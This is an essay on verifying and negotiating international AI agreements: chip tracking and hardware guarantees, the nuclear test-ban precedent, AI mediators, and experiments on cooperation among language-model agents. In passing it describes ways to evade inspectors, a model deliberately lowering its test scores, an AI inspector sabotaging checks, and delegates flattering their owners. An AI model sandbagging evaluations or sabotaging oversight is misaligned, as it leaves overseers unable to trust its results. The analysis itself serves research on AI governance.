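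A crisis can also make parties willing to agree when they weren't before. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a direct line between their capitals and, with Britain, on a partial ban on nuclear tests. Jedlička argues more generally that a single catastrophe can permanently change a society's course. But relying on a crisis is risky, because it may be too mild to change minds or too severe to survive. It may also leave little time to think. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that if the missile crisis had unfolded ten times as fast, it would have lasted 31 hours, and Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

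Too much pessimism about later bargains is dangerous. Jedlička cites the sociologist Robert Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. A government that cannot get an agreement now, and is convinced that the chance for one will soon be gone, has a strong reason to race.

Acting early also has a drawback, which David Collingridge described in 1980 as the dilemma of control. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, it has become so embedded that changing it is slow and expensive. MacAskill and Moorhouse support the first half of the dilemma when they concede that people in 1925 could not have foreseen many of the major challenges of the following century. If early rules last for sixty years, any mistakes in them will last that long too.

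A limit on training computation shows how an agreement can go wrong in this way. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued for three years, a fixed limit would then allow a level of performance that required 27 times as much computation when the parties signed. The parties could plan to tighten the limit each year, but only because the trend is already visible. A promise to share the gains would remain suitable for longer than a technical limit, although the parties would still have to agree on what counts as 20% of power.

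## Verification: whether AI can make compliance easier to check

A limit on training computation may go out of date quickly, but it at least gives inspectors something physical to check. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips and a great deal of electricity, and fewer than twenty factories make such chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines how the United States and China could each confirm that the other was keeping an agreement on AI, even if either was willing to spend billions of dollars on cheating. It starts with ways to check the chips, then moves on to the models.

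### From chips to models

Inspectors first need to know where the chips are. Each country would declare its AI data centres and enter every chip in a register. Inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the register and install cameras to check that nobody moves the chips afterwards. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

The next task is to find out what the chips are doing. The operator of a data centre would keep a log of every job and argue that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 chips, which run for 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and inspectors can confirm how 6.8 million of those were used. If a forbidden run takes 1 million chip-hours, the remaining 0.4 million are not enough. But small gaps in the log matter more the longer an agreement lasts, because the unexplained hours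 add up. After three months they would total 1.2 million, enough for a forbidden run carried out in pieces.

Inspectors could check a log by repeating some of the jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and comparing the results. They could also read the code of a permitted job once, measure the chips' power use while it runs, and later check only that the power follows the same pattern. Or they could divide the chips into groups of, say, 128 and let very little data pass between groups. The chips could still answer users' questions in text, but the groups could not exchange updates fast enough to train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this may be one of the most effective methods if countries need verification soon, because it uses existing technology and reveals no code. It would hinder some permitted uses, such as generating video, and might stop working if developers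 changed how they train models.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all the data that enters and leaves a cluster of chips. This would give inspectors raw evidence of how the operator used the cluster, but they would still have to work out whether that use was allowed.

Tests of a finished model are worth little if the developer then deploys a different one. A trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data even from the chip's owner, could help detect a swap by computing a short fingerprint of the model during the test and again during deployment. Ansari (2026) notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the versions built into AI chips don't yet work across many chips at once, as frontier training requires. A developer, or the model itself, might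 also deliberately lower the model's test scores, and Scher and Thiergart think it may be impossible to rule this out for sufficiently advanced systems.

An agreement might also restrict research, since better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Some are not ready for use. Research is probably harder to check than large training runs, because a promising idea may need only a few people and a modest number of chips.

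### Chips that nobody declared

All of these checks apply to chips that inspectors know about. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) expect that as the number of chips needed for a violation falls, the search for undeclared chips will be the first to fail. The table shows why, giving each site's computing power as the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | Cooling equipment | Data centres it could hide among |
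|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, unusual on so small a building | Roughly 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | Between 1,325 and 30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | 10,000 to 30,000, plus millions of businesses that use similar amounts of power |

Koopmanschap and Barten rely on one open study of satellite detection, in which a classifier found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. But these results assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, although they think the larger size would be hard to hide.

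Sales records help trace AI chips but leave a large gap. The research organisation Epoch AI identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, but traced only 15% of the total to specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

A state that cheats could also spread its chips across several sites. Scher and Thiergart imagine splitting 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each. Even if this made training 30% more expensive, a state could afford it, and each site would use only about as much power as 5,500 American homes. Better algorithms make hiding even easier. If the computation needed for a given level of performance keeps falling threefold each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today will take about 11,000 in two years. In three years it will take about 3,700, which would fit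 in a single site too small for satellites to detect reliably.

If inspectors follow every new chip from the factory, they have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement begins. Every month that factories sell chips without a register adds to the stock that inspectors would have to find under a later agreement. Some of those chips will wear out in the meantime, but better algorithms will make the rest more useful to a cheater.

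### Chips with built-in guarantees

A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is a proposed second processor that would sit beside an AI chip and check what the chip does. It could count the chip's operations, compare the chip's memory with the operator's log, or stop the chip from running without a valid licence. Both processors would sit in an enclosure that disables the chip if anyone tampers with the enclosure. An international body could update the second processor's rules remotely. With such chips, inspectors could be confident that a country was keeping an agreement while learning less about its AI work.

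Ansari quotes the designers, Petrie and colleagues, who are confident that some version of their design is feasible but warn that early versions may have to compromise on security. Scher and Thiergart estimate that a version fitted to existing chips would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Designing new AI chips with the same protection would take longer.

Rivals would also have to trust the device, and the Underhanded C Contest showed that a program both sides have inspected can still hide a flaw. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that rivals could design the device together and justify every choice to each other. If the rivals cannot work that closely, each bloc could supply its own processor, and the device would lock whenever the two processors gave different results.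 Each bloc could also build its own enclosure, with one inside the other. Aarne and Petrie think this duplication would be affordable if it raised the extra cost from, say, 5% to 10%.

To catch tampering during production, Aarne and Petrie propose thoroughly testing a random sample of about one in every thousand finished devices. The chance that the sample includes at least one of n compromised devices is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is 99.3% for 5,000 compromised devices, 63% for 1,000 and 0.1% for one. Sampling would therefore be a good defence against a state that needs thousands of compromised devices to train a model in secret, but it would do almost nothing to stop a state that wants to smuggle out a finished model, which might take only one device. These figures assume that the tests would detect every compromised device in the sample.

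### What is ready, and what inspectors can do instead

Scher and Thiergart estimated how much research and development each method still needed in November 2024:

| Method | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Chip register, inspections to count chips, satellite images, interviews, whistleblower programmes | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of everything carried in and out of data centres | Under 2 years |
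| Confirming that the tested model is the deployed one | 1–4 years |
| AI that reviews secret material and reports only the result | 1–4 years |
| Enclosures that reveal tampering | 1–5 years |
| Locating chips by how quickly they respond to signals | 2–4 years |
| Restrictions built into nearly all AI chips | 2–6 years |
| AI systems that refuse to help break treaties | 1–100 years, with a question mark |

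These are rough guesses that assume somebody does the work. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 hardware mechanisms and found the same pattern. Inspections and power monitoring are available now, but the mechanisms that treaties most need are the least mature. For example, chips that securely count their own operations would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use.

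But countries do not have to wait for most of this technology, because physical access can often replace it. Inspectors can visit and count chips that cannot report their location, and they can watch developers test a model if no sealed environment is secure enough for the tests. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, would require the operator to switch the chips off if no method gave enough assurance, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off.

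How much verification technology an agreement needs depends on what it allows. Inspectors could check a complete shutdown of known chips with existing methods. An agreement that bans large training runs but lets companies use the same chips to serve customers is harder to check, and one that also protects every participant's secrets is harder still. For declared chips, better tools would mainly make inspections less intrusive and give participants more freedom to keep using AI.

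Secrecy could still decide whether governments sign. Scher and Thiergart expect that a state's model code may one day be as secret as the location of its nuclear weapons, and a government might refuse to let foreign inspectors near it. They recommend building AI data centres away from military sites so that inspections expose as little else as possible. Their optimism about physical access also depends on assuming strong political will, which they compare to a global version of the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001.

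### A confidential AI inspector

AI might offer an inspector that the parties can erase, whereas a human inspector would remember a rival's secrets. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a version in which organisation A wants to convince organisation B that it is keeping a deal, without showing B its data. They jointly hire an AI auditor and agree on the questions it should answer. The auditor reads all of A's data and requests anything important that seems to be missing. It then reports its answers to both parties, along with how confident it is that A gave it full access and didn't try to mislead it. Finally, A's data is deleted from the auditor's servers.

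Such an auditor could check things that can't be determined from a chip register, such as whether the work that Anthropic exempts from its waiting period is safety research. It could read the research plans and tell a competitor only whether each project met an agreed definition.

But even short answers reveal information. Twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between about a million (2²⁰) possibilities. A rival that could choose each question after hearing the answer to the previous one might learn a great deal about A's work without seeing any of its data. The parties would therefore need to limit the questions as well as erase the data.

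Forethought ranks six tools roughly by how achievable they are with present technology, and puts this one last. The most useful versions would need to be extremely reliable. The inspected party might alter its records, perhaps using AI, or show the auditor a counterfeit of its systems, so one of the first projects Forethought suggests is a program meant to detect whether its environment is real. The inspected party must also be sure that its information won't leak, and both parties must trust whoever made the auditor.

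The tool may also need a large upfront investment, and many of its benefits would go to society in general, so Forethought doubts that commercial incentives will be enough to fund it. Scher and Thiergart add that a model capable enough for the job may not be trustworthy, and that it would have to resist inputs designed to make it misbehave.

Forethought suggests legal and financial audits as possible early uses for an AI auditor. These would show how often it makes mistakes in ordinary work. But success with companies that mostly tell the truth would be weak evidence that it could handle a government that had spent years preparing to deceive it.

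### What the nuclear test ban shows

Even perfect verification would not bring agreement if something else stood in the way. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, is a good test of this because its verification works well. Its designers planned a worldwide network of 321 monitoring stations to detect explosions of about one kiloton, a small fraction of the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Different stations detect vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-pitched sound in the air, or radioactive particles and gases. The network detected all six tests that North Korea announced between 2006 and 2017, including the first, which was probably smaller than one kiloton and took place when the network was far from complete. A very small or carefully muffled test might still escape detection.

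Yet the treaty is not in force, because 44 named states must ratify it first. At the end of 2023, nine of those ratifications were missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel had signed but not ratified, and Russia had just withdrawn its ratification. When the American Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, opponents argued that small tests might go undetected and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. India objected that the treaty set no timetable for the nuclear powers to disarm. Better sensors would address only the objection about undetected tests.

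The report of the 1958 Conference of Experts in Geneva shows that Western and Soviet-bloc scientists took less than two months to agree on a network of 160 to 170 land stations and about ten ships to monitor a test ban. They accepted that the network would be unable to identify some events, which inspectors would have to investigate on the spot. This does not fit well with the claim by some writers on arms control that the pursuit of technical perfection delayed the test-ban talks. These writers argue that engineers tried to make the monitoring system better than governments needed, which let opponents say that any achievable system fell short.

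The claim better fits what happened next. New data from American underground tests suggested that the network would have more trouble telling explosions from earthquakes than the scientists had thought. Theorists also calculated that a large underground cavity could muffle an explosion. Opponents of a ban used both findings, but the weaknesses were real. By early 1963 the two sides were arguing over how many inspections to allow each year. The United States wanted seven, and the Soviet Union, which regarded inspections as a cover for spying, would accept no more than three. It is hard to think of a technical standard that seven inspections would meet and three would not. That year the two sides agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were hardest to check.

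Doubts about verification limited what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered, but they don't explain why the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is still not in force. Technical work helped once governments were ready to use it. From 1976, an international group of scientists designed and tested a system for sharing seismic data, though political talks made little progress for most of the period before full negotiations began in 1994. Those negotiations took less than three years. This history supports developing verification for AI before governments are ready to agree, but it also gives reason to doubt that the tools will make them ready.

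### Whether AI favours the inspector or the cheat

AI can already help inspectors decide where to look. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy from measurements such as power use and network traffic. But the operators in these tests were not trying to deceive anyone, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against operators who are. Scher and Thiergart suspect that an operator could disguise training as ordinary use, for example by slowing it down by 20%.

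Even without disguises, a classifier with 95% accuracy will raise mostly false alarms if cheating is rare. Suppose 5 of 1,000 sites are cheating, and the classifier is right 95% of the time about both honest and dishonest sites. It will flag about 5 cheating sites and 50 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms will be false. No government could base an accusation on such an alarm, but inspectors would have to visit only about 55 sites instead of 1,000.

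AI can also help those who want to cheat. Security planners today assume that the most serious kind of attack on a data centre would involve about 1,000 people working over several years. Scher and Thiergart warn that a future attack could look more like the work of 100,000 AIs, each as good as a human expert or better. These AIs might find flaws in chips that take years to replace, break the cryptography that protects them, or discover ways to make advanced chips outside the factories that inspectors watch. An AI inspector with goals of its own might even sabotage the checks. Scher and Thiergart also expect AI to strengthen some defences, but they think it is probably futile to try to design verification now that could withstand superintelligence. The newer work does not settle Assadi's doubt about whether technology will favour transparency or deception.

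Counting chips and monitoring their electricity supply should hold up better against clever attackers than software that judges what the chips are doing. An AI might forge a log or fool an auditor that reads only digital records, but it cannot train a model on chips that have no power. These physical checks could still fail if AI-designed algorithms reduce the number of chips a violation requires until the undeclared ones are enough.

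## AI mediators and negotiators working for human parties

AI might also help the parties write the terms that inspectors check. Forethought sketches an AI mediator for groups of 3 to 300 people. It reads the background to a decision and interviews each person briefly and in private. It then maps where they agree and disagree, researches the open questions, and goes back to the people whose answers are most likely to change its assessment. It then drafts a statement or a next step. People approve the draft or object, and the mediator keeps revising to find the widest support it can.

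Human mediators work in a similar way when they have time, which they often lack. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) cites a survey of over 1,000 mediators, in which 34% skipped substantive talks with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61% skipped them in family cases. An AI could hold these talks with every party at once.

### The Habermas Machine

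*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of AI mediation. The researchers named their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, and trained it from Chinchilla, a language model that is now several generations old.

Groups of about five people discussed questions of British policy, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system then used these rankings to simulate an election and showed the group the winners. Members criticised their favourite in private, and the system used the criticism to write new versions. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

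The experiments involved 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom, most recruited online, with a separate representative sample of 200. In one experiment, 75 groups compared the machine's statements with those of a human mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time, a modest lead over human mediators who were not professionals. This comparison did not include the round of criticism.

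The effect on people's opinions matters more for agreement. Tessler and colleagues found that the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other grew by about eight percentage points. In one set of groups, the proportion that were unanimous rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read each other's opinions did not converge. But groups converged similarly in rounds where they preferred the human mediator's statement, so the cause may be private mediation in general and not AI. In the representative sample, there was some evidence that groups moved in the same direction on five of nine questions, but they did not move on Brexit.

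Critics question the goal of AI mediation as well as its results. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. It also says critics commonly argue that participants must be able to trace and contest how a mediator represents them. In a survey described in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026), 1,850 Germans were less willing to join a deliberation if AI facilitated it, although the survey didn't show them what an AI mediator produces. A government that signed an AI-drafted treaty would have to defend it to voters with similar doubts.

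### From a discussion to a dispute

Citizens who endorse a statement about the voting age give nothing up, and nobody has to carry the statement out, but rivals who sign a deal make real sacrifices. Each rival can also walk away and may gain by misstating what it would accept.

The Habermas Machine has some protection against exaggeration because it counts only how people rank the statements. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a follow-up essay, explains that a system that also counted how strongly people felt would reward them for overstating it. But rivals usually need to know something about how strongly each side feels, since they gain by trading an issue that matters little to them for one that matters a lot. The essay also points out that resolving a conflict may depend on trust and empathy between the parties. Private interviews with a machine do little to build either,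 and a policy that everyone supports in principle may fail in practice without trust and empathy.

Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a situation closer to a bargain in *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*. A buyer believes that an online shop sent the wrong basketball jersey, the seller refuses a refund, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The two must settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies. People played the seller in 164 disputes, and a language model played the buyer. Sellers divided 100 points among the issues to show how much each one mattered to them. They earned a bonus for winning the issues they had marked as important, but no bonus if either side walked away.

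Disputes ended in a walkout 47% of the time with an AI mediator, 54% with no mediator, and 58% with an inexperienced human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting a seven-point gap would take roughly 800 disputes per group, and this experiment had between 50 and 59. Sellers' messages became less negative after the AI spoke, as scored by another language model. The AI suggested a trade-off at 38% of its opportunities, compared with 7% for the human mediators. When the two sides cared about different issues, the AI may also have helped them find deals worth more in total, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance.

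Both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue. Real rivals would hesitate to share this information, and might falsify it if they did.

An AI mediator can also make people less flexible. In an experiment by Bergen and Kraus, 38 students prepared for a dispute between roommates by talking for about ten minutes to an AI or to a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups, and the AI guessed the students' preferences more accurately. But the AI also affirmed their statements about twice as often. On average, the disputed issues became slightly more important to students who talked to the AI and slightly less important to those who talked to a person. In a second study, new instructions cut the AI's affirmations to the human level. The first study measured how prepared students felt,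 not whether they later reached better deals.

### Delegates, and systems that forget

Even a fast mediator needs people to read its drafts and reply. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining limit on AI mediation and proposes AI representatives that deliberate on people's behalf. Forethought suggests a similar approach to negotiations, in which each party would tell its own delegate what it wants, and the delegates would bargain through a neutral system that receives everyone's confidential information but does not share it. A delegate would bring its party a proposal, or a question if it was too unsure of the party's view on something important.

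*SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of AI delegates working for fictional clients, concludes that reaching an agreement does not show that the delegate represented its client faithfully. A delegate might aim to please its owner in the short term, which Forethought regards as an unsolved problem. Some parties will also have better delegates than others.

AI delegates can be made to forget what they have heard, so they could help with a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described. An investor won't pay for an idea without seeing it, and an inventor who shows it first may never be paid. In *NDAI Agreements* (2025), Stephenson and colleagues propose that both sides send delegates into a trusted execution environment, the kind of sealed hardware that could also help inspectors check AI models. The hardware releases the deal if the delegates reach one, and otherwise deletes everything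 they said.

Suppose the inventor reveals an idea worth 100 and could get 20 for it without the investor. In the model, the delegates split the remaining 80 equally, so the inventor gets 60 and the investor 40. Revealing more of the idea increases both the total to be divided and the amount the inventor receives, so the inventor does best by revealing all of it, provided that the delegates are perfectly loyal and the hardware is secure enough for an idea of that value.

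The hardware is not fully secure. Schlegel and Sun (2025) report in *Conditional Recall* that running AI models inside it slows recent Nvidia chips by no more than 7%, but they also list attacks that extract secrets by, for example, observing how a program uses memory. Forethought thinks the security needed for high-stakes negotiations isn't possible today.

A delegate must also recognise when it is safe to talk. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) had ten language models answer an investor's questions about an invention, 2,000 times in total. They varied what each model learned about its surroundings, and another model scored how much the answers revealed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

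| What the delegate was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and a hardware check confirms it | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, but a hardware check fails | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less when the check failed. When it passed, seven revealed more than they had on the bare claim of security, and three revealed less. On average, the unsupported claim influenced the models more than the proof that followed it. No model ran in secure hardware, and better training might fix the problem. But for now, AI delegates could lose much of the benefit of a system that doesn't retain information. In an earlier trial with the board game Diplomacy, AI players with access to such a system formed fewer and weaker alliances.

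*Using AI and cryptography to make cooperation rational*, an untested proposal, applies the idea to AI developers. Each laboratory would send a sealed mediator its true position, such as a willingness to pause large training runs if its competitors do the same. The mediator would return either the minimum terms of a deal or a message that no deal is possible, and then delete the positions. If only two laboratories took part, each would learn from a failed attempt that the other had rejected every deal the first would accept, so the proposal's claim that a failed attempt would do no harm is not quite true. A laboratory could also work out its rival's limit by making many attempts with different demands. The proposal acknowledges that parties may submit false positions, and that the strongest party may prefer to keep its bargaining advantages.

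### What no mediator can fix while parties can lie

Parties who misrepresent their positions are a problem for any mediator, however intelligent. Suppose a seller and a buyer each know only what an object is worth to themselves, and neither can be sure that a worthwhile trade exists. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) proved in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* that no procedure can guarantee a trade whenever the buyer values the object more, unless an outsider pays a subsidy. The proof assumes that both sides are free to lie or decline to take part.

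The reason is that the mediator has to pay to get honest statements from both sides. Suppose each side's value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and the object is worth 0.3 to the seller and 0.7 to the buyer. A buyer whose price depends on its own stated value will understate it. The mediator can prevent this by charging the buyer the seller's figure, 0.3, and can keep the seller honest by paying it the buyer's figure, 0.7. Neither side can then improve its price by lying, but the mediator has to supply the missing 0.4. Averaged over all possible pairs of values, this subsidy is 1/6, which equals the parties' average combined gain from trading.

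Without a subsidy, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. A simple procedure can reach this limit. Each side names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's. The seller has reason to ask for more than the item is worth to them, and the buyer has reason to offer less. In the equilibrium that reaches the limit, a seller with a value of 0.40 asks for about 0.52, and a buyer with a value of 0.60 offers about 0.48. The deal fails, although both would have gained from trading at 0.50.

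Half of all pairs could gain from trading, but only 9/32 of all pairs (28%) do trade, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. These are the least valuable deals, so the average gain across all pairs falls by only about 16%, from 1/6 to 9/64.

These percentages apply only to this example, and the loss in a negotiation about AI could be much larger or smaller. The deals that fail are those from which the two parties gain least, but such a deal could still matter greatly to everyone else. Two developers who would gain only slightly from a joint pause might fail to agree on one, even if it would greatly reduce the danger to the public. A government could then have good reason to pay the subsidy.

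Deleting disclosed information does not solve this problem. The inventor in the earlier example gains by revealing more, because the two sides are dividing the idea's value. But a seller who reveals the lowest price it would accept only weakens its position, even if the hardware deletes the figure afterwards.

Proof can solve this problem, because a mediator that can check both values can set a price halfway between them, and no worthwhile trade fails. The parties may even volunteer the proof. Suppose several developers want compensation for pausing, and each says a pause would be very costly. The one with the highest costs gains by opening its accounts. Anyone who stays silent then looks cheaper to compensate, so the developer with the next-highest costs opens its accounts too, and so on. Schlegel and Sun note that the standard theory of this process assumes nobody can take back what they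 have disclosed, so systems that forget could change what parties choose to reveal.

The theorem also does not apply if both sides already know that some deal would benefit them both. If both know that the object is worth less than 0.5 to the seller and more than 0.5 to the buyer, they can trade at 0.5 without revealing anything else.

### Which failed agreements these tools could rescue

One of the jersey disputes seems like a failure that a good mediator could prevent. Buyer and seller had both accepted a return for a full refund, but then quarrelled over the reviews and an apology until the talks collapsed, even though a human mediator was present. AI developers could similarly lose an agreement over how to define safety research or when a pause begins. An AI mediator could search across dozens of such details for packages that give each developer what it cares about most. It could also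 save drafting time, since the Habermas Machine wrote a statement in seconds while human mediators needed several minutes. But boards and legislatures would still take as long as they do now to approve the result. Secrecy is a harder obstacle, because a confidential mediator would need better hardware than exists today.

But a developer that expects to win the race may prefer racing to any terms its rivals would accept. The bargaining range is then empty, so there is no deal for a mediator to find. A mediator can also find a deal that the parties cannot rely on. In the earlier example of shifting power, a mediator could propose a lasting split within seconds, but B would still refuse because A could not commit to keeping it.

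## How language-model agents cooperate and negotiate in experiments

A party may also let an AI agent decide for it, rather than only advise it or carry its messages. It then matters how the agent behaves when it could gain at the other parties' expense. Researchers test this by putting language models into games that economists first designed for people.

Two early studies date from 2024, and *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) summarises their results. In GovSim, Piatti and colleagues gave groups of agents a shared resource to manage, and smaller models consistently used it up despite good intentions. Vallinder and Hughes used a donor game, in which a player can give something up so that another player gains more. Various social norms emerged among agents that played repeatedly and went through selection between generations.

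### One round of a public-goods game

In a public-goods game, players can contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, including those who contribute nothing. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) uses a version with four players who each start with 100 points. All four decide at the same time whether to contribute their 100 points or keep them. The experimenters then double the pot and divide it equally among the four.

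If everyone contributes, the pot of 400 points doubles to 800 and each player gets 200. If nobody does, each player keeps 100. A player who keeps its points while the other three contribute gets 250, which is its own 100 plus a quarter of the doubled pot of 600.

| Number of others who contribute | Points for contributing | Points for keeping |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 200 |
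| 3 | 200 | 250 |

A player who contributes its 100 points gets only 50 back from them, whatever the others do, while each of the other players gains 50. Players who care only about their own points in this round will therefore contribute nothing, and four such players end up with half of what they would have had if all had contributed.

Li and Shirado ran this round 100 times with each of eight models. Four were reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before they answer. Each had a counterpart from the same developer that answered more directly.

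| Developer and models | Contributions without reasoning | Contributions with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o and o1 | 96 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash Thinking | 100 of 100 | 2 of 100 |
| DeepSeek: V3 and R1 | 23 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without and with extended thinking | 99 of 100 | 93 of 100 |

The reasoning model contributed less in every pair, but the gap was small for Claude, and DeepSeek's V3 rarely contributed even without reasoning. The two models in a pair may differ in other ways, so Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason. When it had to write out five or six steps before deciding, its contribution rate fell by about 60%. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate almost as much.

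Keeping the points is the correct choice for a player who wants as many points as possible and expects to play once. The instructions gave the models no goal and stated only that future interaction was uncertain, so this result doesn't show that reasoning makes models greedy in general.

Repeating the game can change the correct answer. Suppose the other three players contribute until somebody free-rides, and then never contribute again. A player who free-rides gains 50 points once but loses 100 in every later round, so contributing is better if the chance of another round is always above one third.

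But o1 did not reach this solution when Li and Shirado had groups play ten rounds, with 100 runs for each mix of models. All-o1 groups contributed only about 20% of the time throughout and earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for all-GPT-4o groups. These figures seem to count a whole group's gain beyond its starting points, which can be at most 4,000.

In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding on it, and GPT-4o contributed less over the rounds. Although o1 contributed somewhat more than it did in groups of only o1, groups with two of each model still ended with contributions below 50%. An owner who compared the two models within a mixed group would prefer o1 as a delegate, even though everyone earns more in a group without it. Such competitive pressure could spread free-riding agents even if nobody wants the overall result.

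### When agents can punish free-riders

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave agents a way to enforce contributions. Seven agents played 15 rounds, and in each round they first chose between two groups. In one group, members could spend a token to give another member one token or to take three away. The other group had no rewards or punishments. Every agent then received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to its group's pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally among the members.

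The incentive to free-ride was stronger here than in Li and Shirado's game. If all seven agents were in the same group, an agent got back only about 0.23 tokens for each one it contributed, compared with 0.5 in the four-player game. Full cooperation would still leave every agent better off, with 52 tokens per round instead of 40.

Llama 3.3 70B, a model without special training in reasoning, contributed an average of 18.7 out of 20 tokens, compared with 18.3 for people in the human experiment on which the game was based. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed an average of 5.4. In 69% of cases it gave five tokens or fewer, which the researchers counted as free-riding and which none of the four non-reasoning models ever did.

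Another reasoning model, o3-mini, doesn't fit the pattern as well. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest reasoning setting to 11.1 at the middle one and 12.6 at the highest. But free-riding was also most common at the highest setting, which the researchers could afford to run only once, compared with five runs for most other models. The results are therefore better evidence that particular models differ than that more reasoning generally means less cooperation.

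Llama agents chose the group with rewards and punishments more than 99% of the time, while o1-mini agents chose it only 28% of the time. This choice resembles deciding whether to sign an enforceable agreement. Enforcement does little about free-riders who can stay outside it, and a pause on AI development has the same problem if a third developer refuses to join.

People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, whereas every model did the opposite, and GPT-4o's agents hardly punished at all. So little punishment was enough to sustain cooperation among agents already inclined to contribute. But Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues doubt whether the models understand deterrence, and a determined free-rider could easily exploit a group that never punishes.

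### Whether newer models cooperate more

GPT-4o and o1 are now several generations old, and tests published in 2026 gave conflicting results for newer models. When the experimenters added no rules to encourage cooperation, every model in *CoopEval* (2026) defected throughout, meaning that it took the choice that benefited itself at the group's expense. This was true of large and small models, with and without reasoning.

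*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) found the reverse in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. Four newer models from three developers leaned towards cooperation in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions.

The difference between the games may explain part of this conflict, since repetition gives players a reason to cooperate. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that reasoning models have more similar cooperation rates than older models and respond mainly to their partner's strategy. Such agents might cooperate only in games that reward cooperation.

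But repetition does not always help. In one of the four dilemmas in *The Memory Curse* (2026), the model GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 87% of the time when it could see no earlier rounds, and 25% of the time when it could see the last 80. The decline was uneven, and results varied widely between runs. Remembering every past defection may make it harder for an agent to restart cooperation. This effect is not inevitable, since Gemma-3-12B cooperated almost every time in the same dilemma, however many rounds it could see.

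*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found that a model's developer explained more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or ability to reason. Four frontier Anthropic models cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, and OpenAI's two newest small models between 1.5% and 6.3%.

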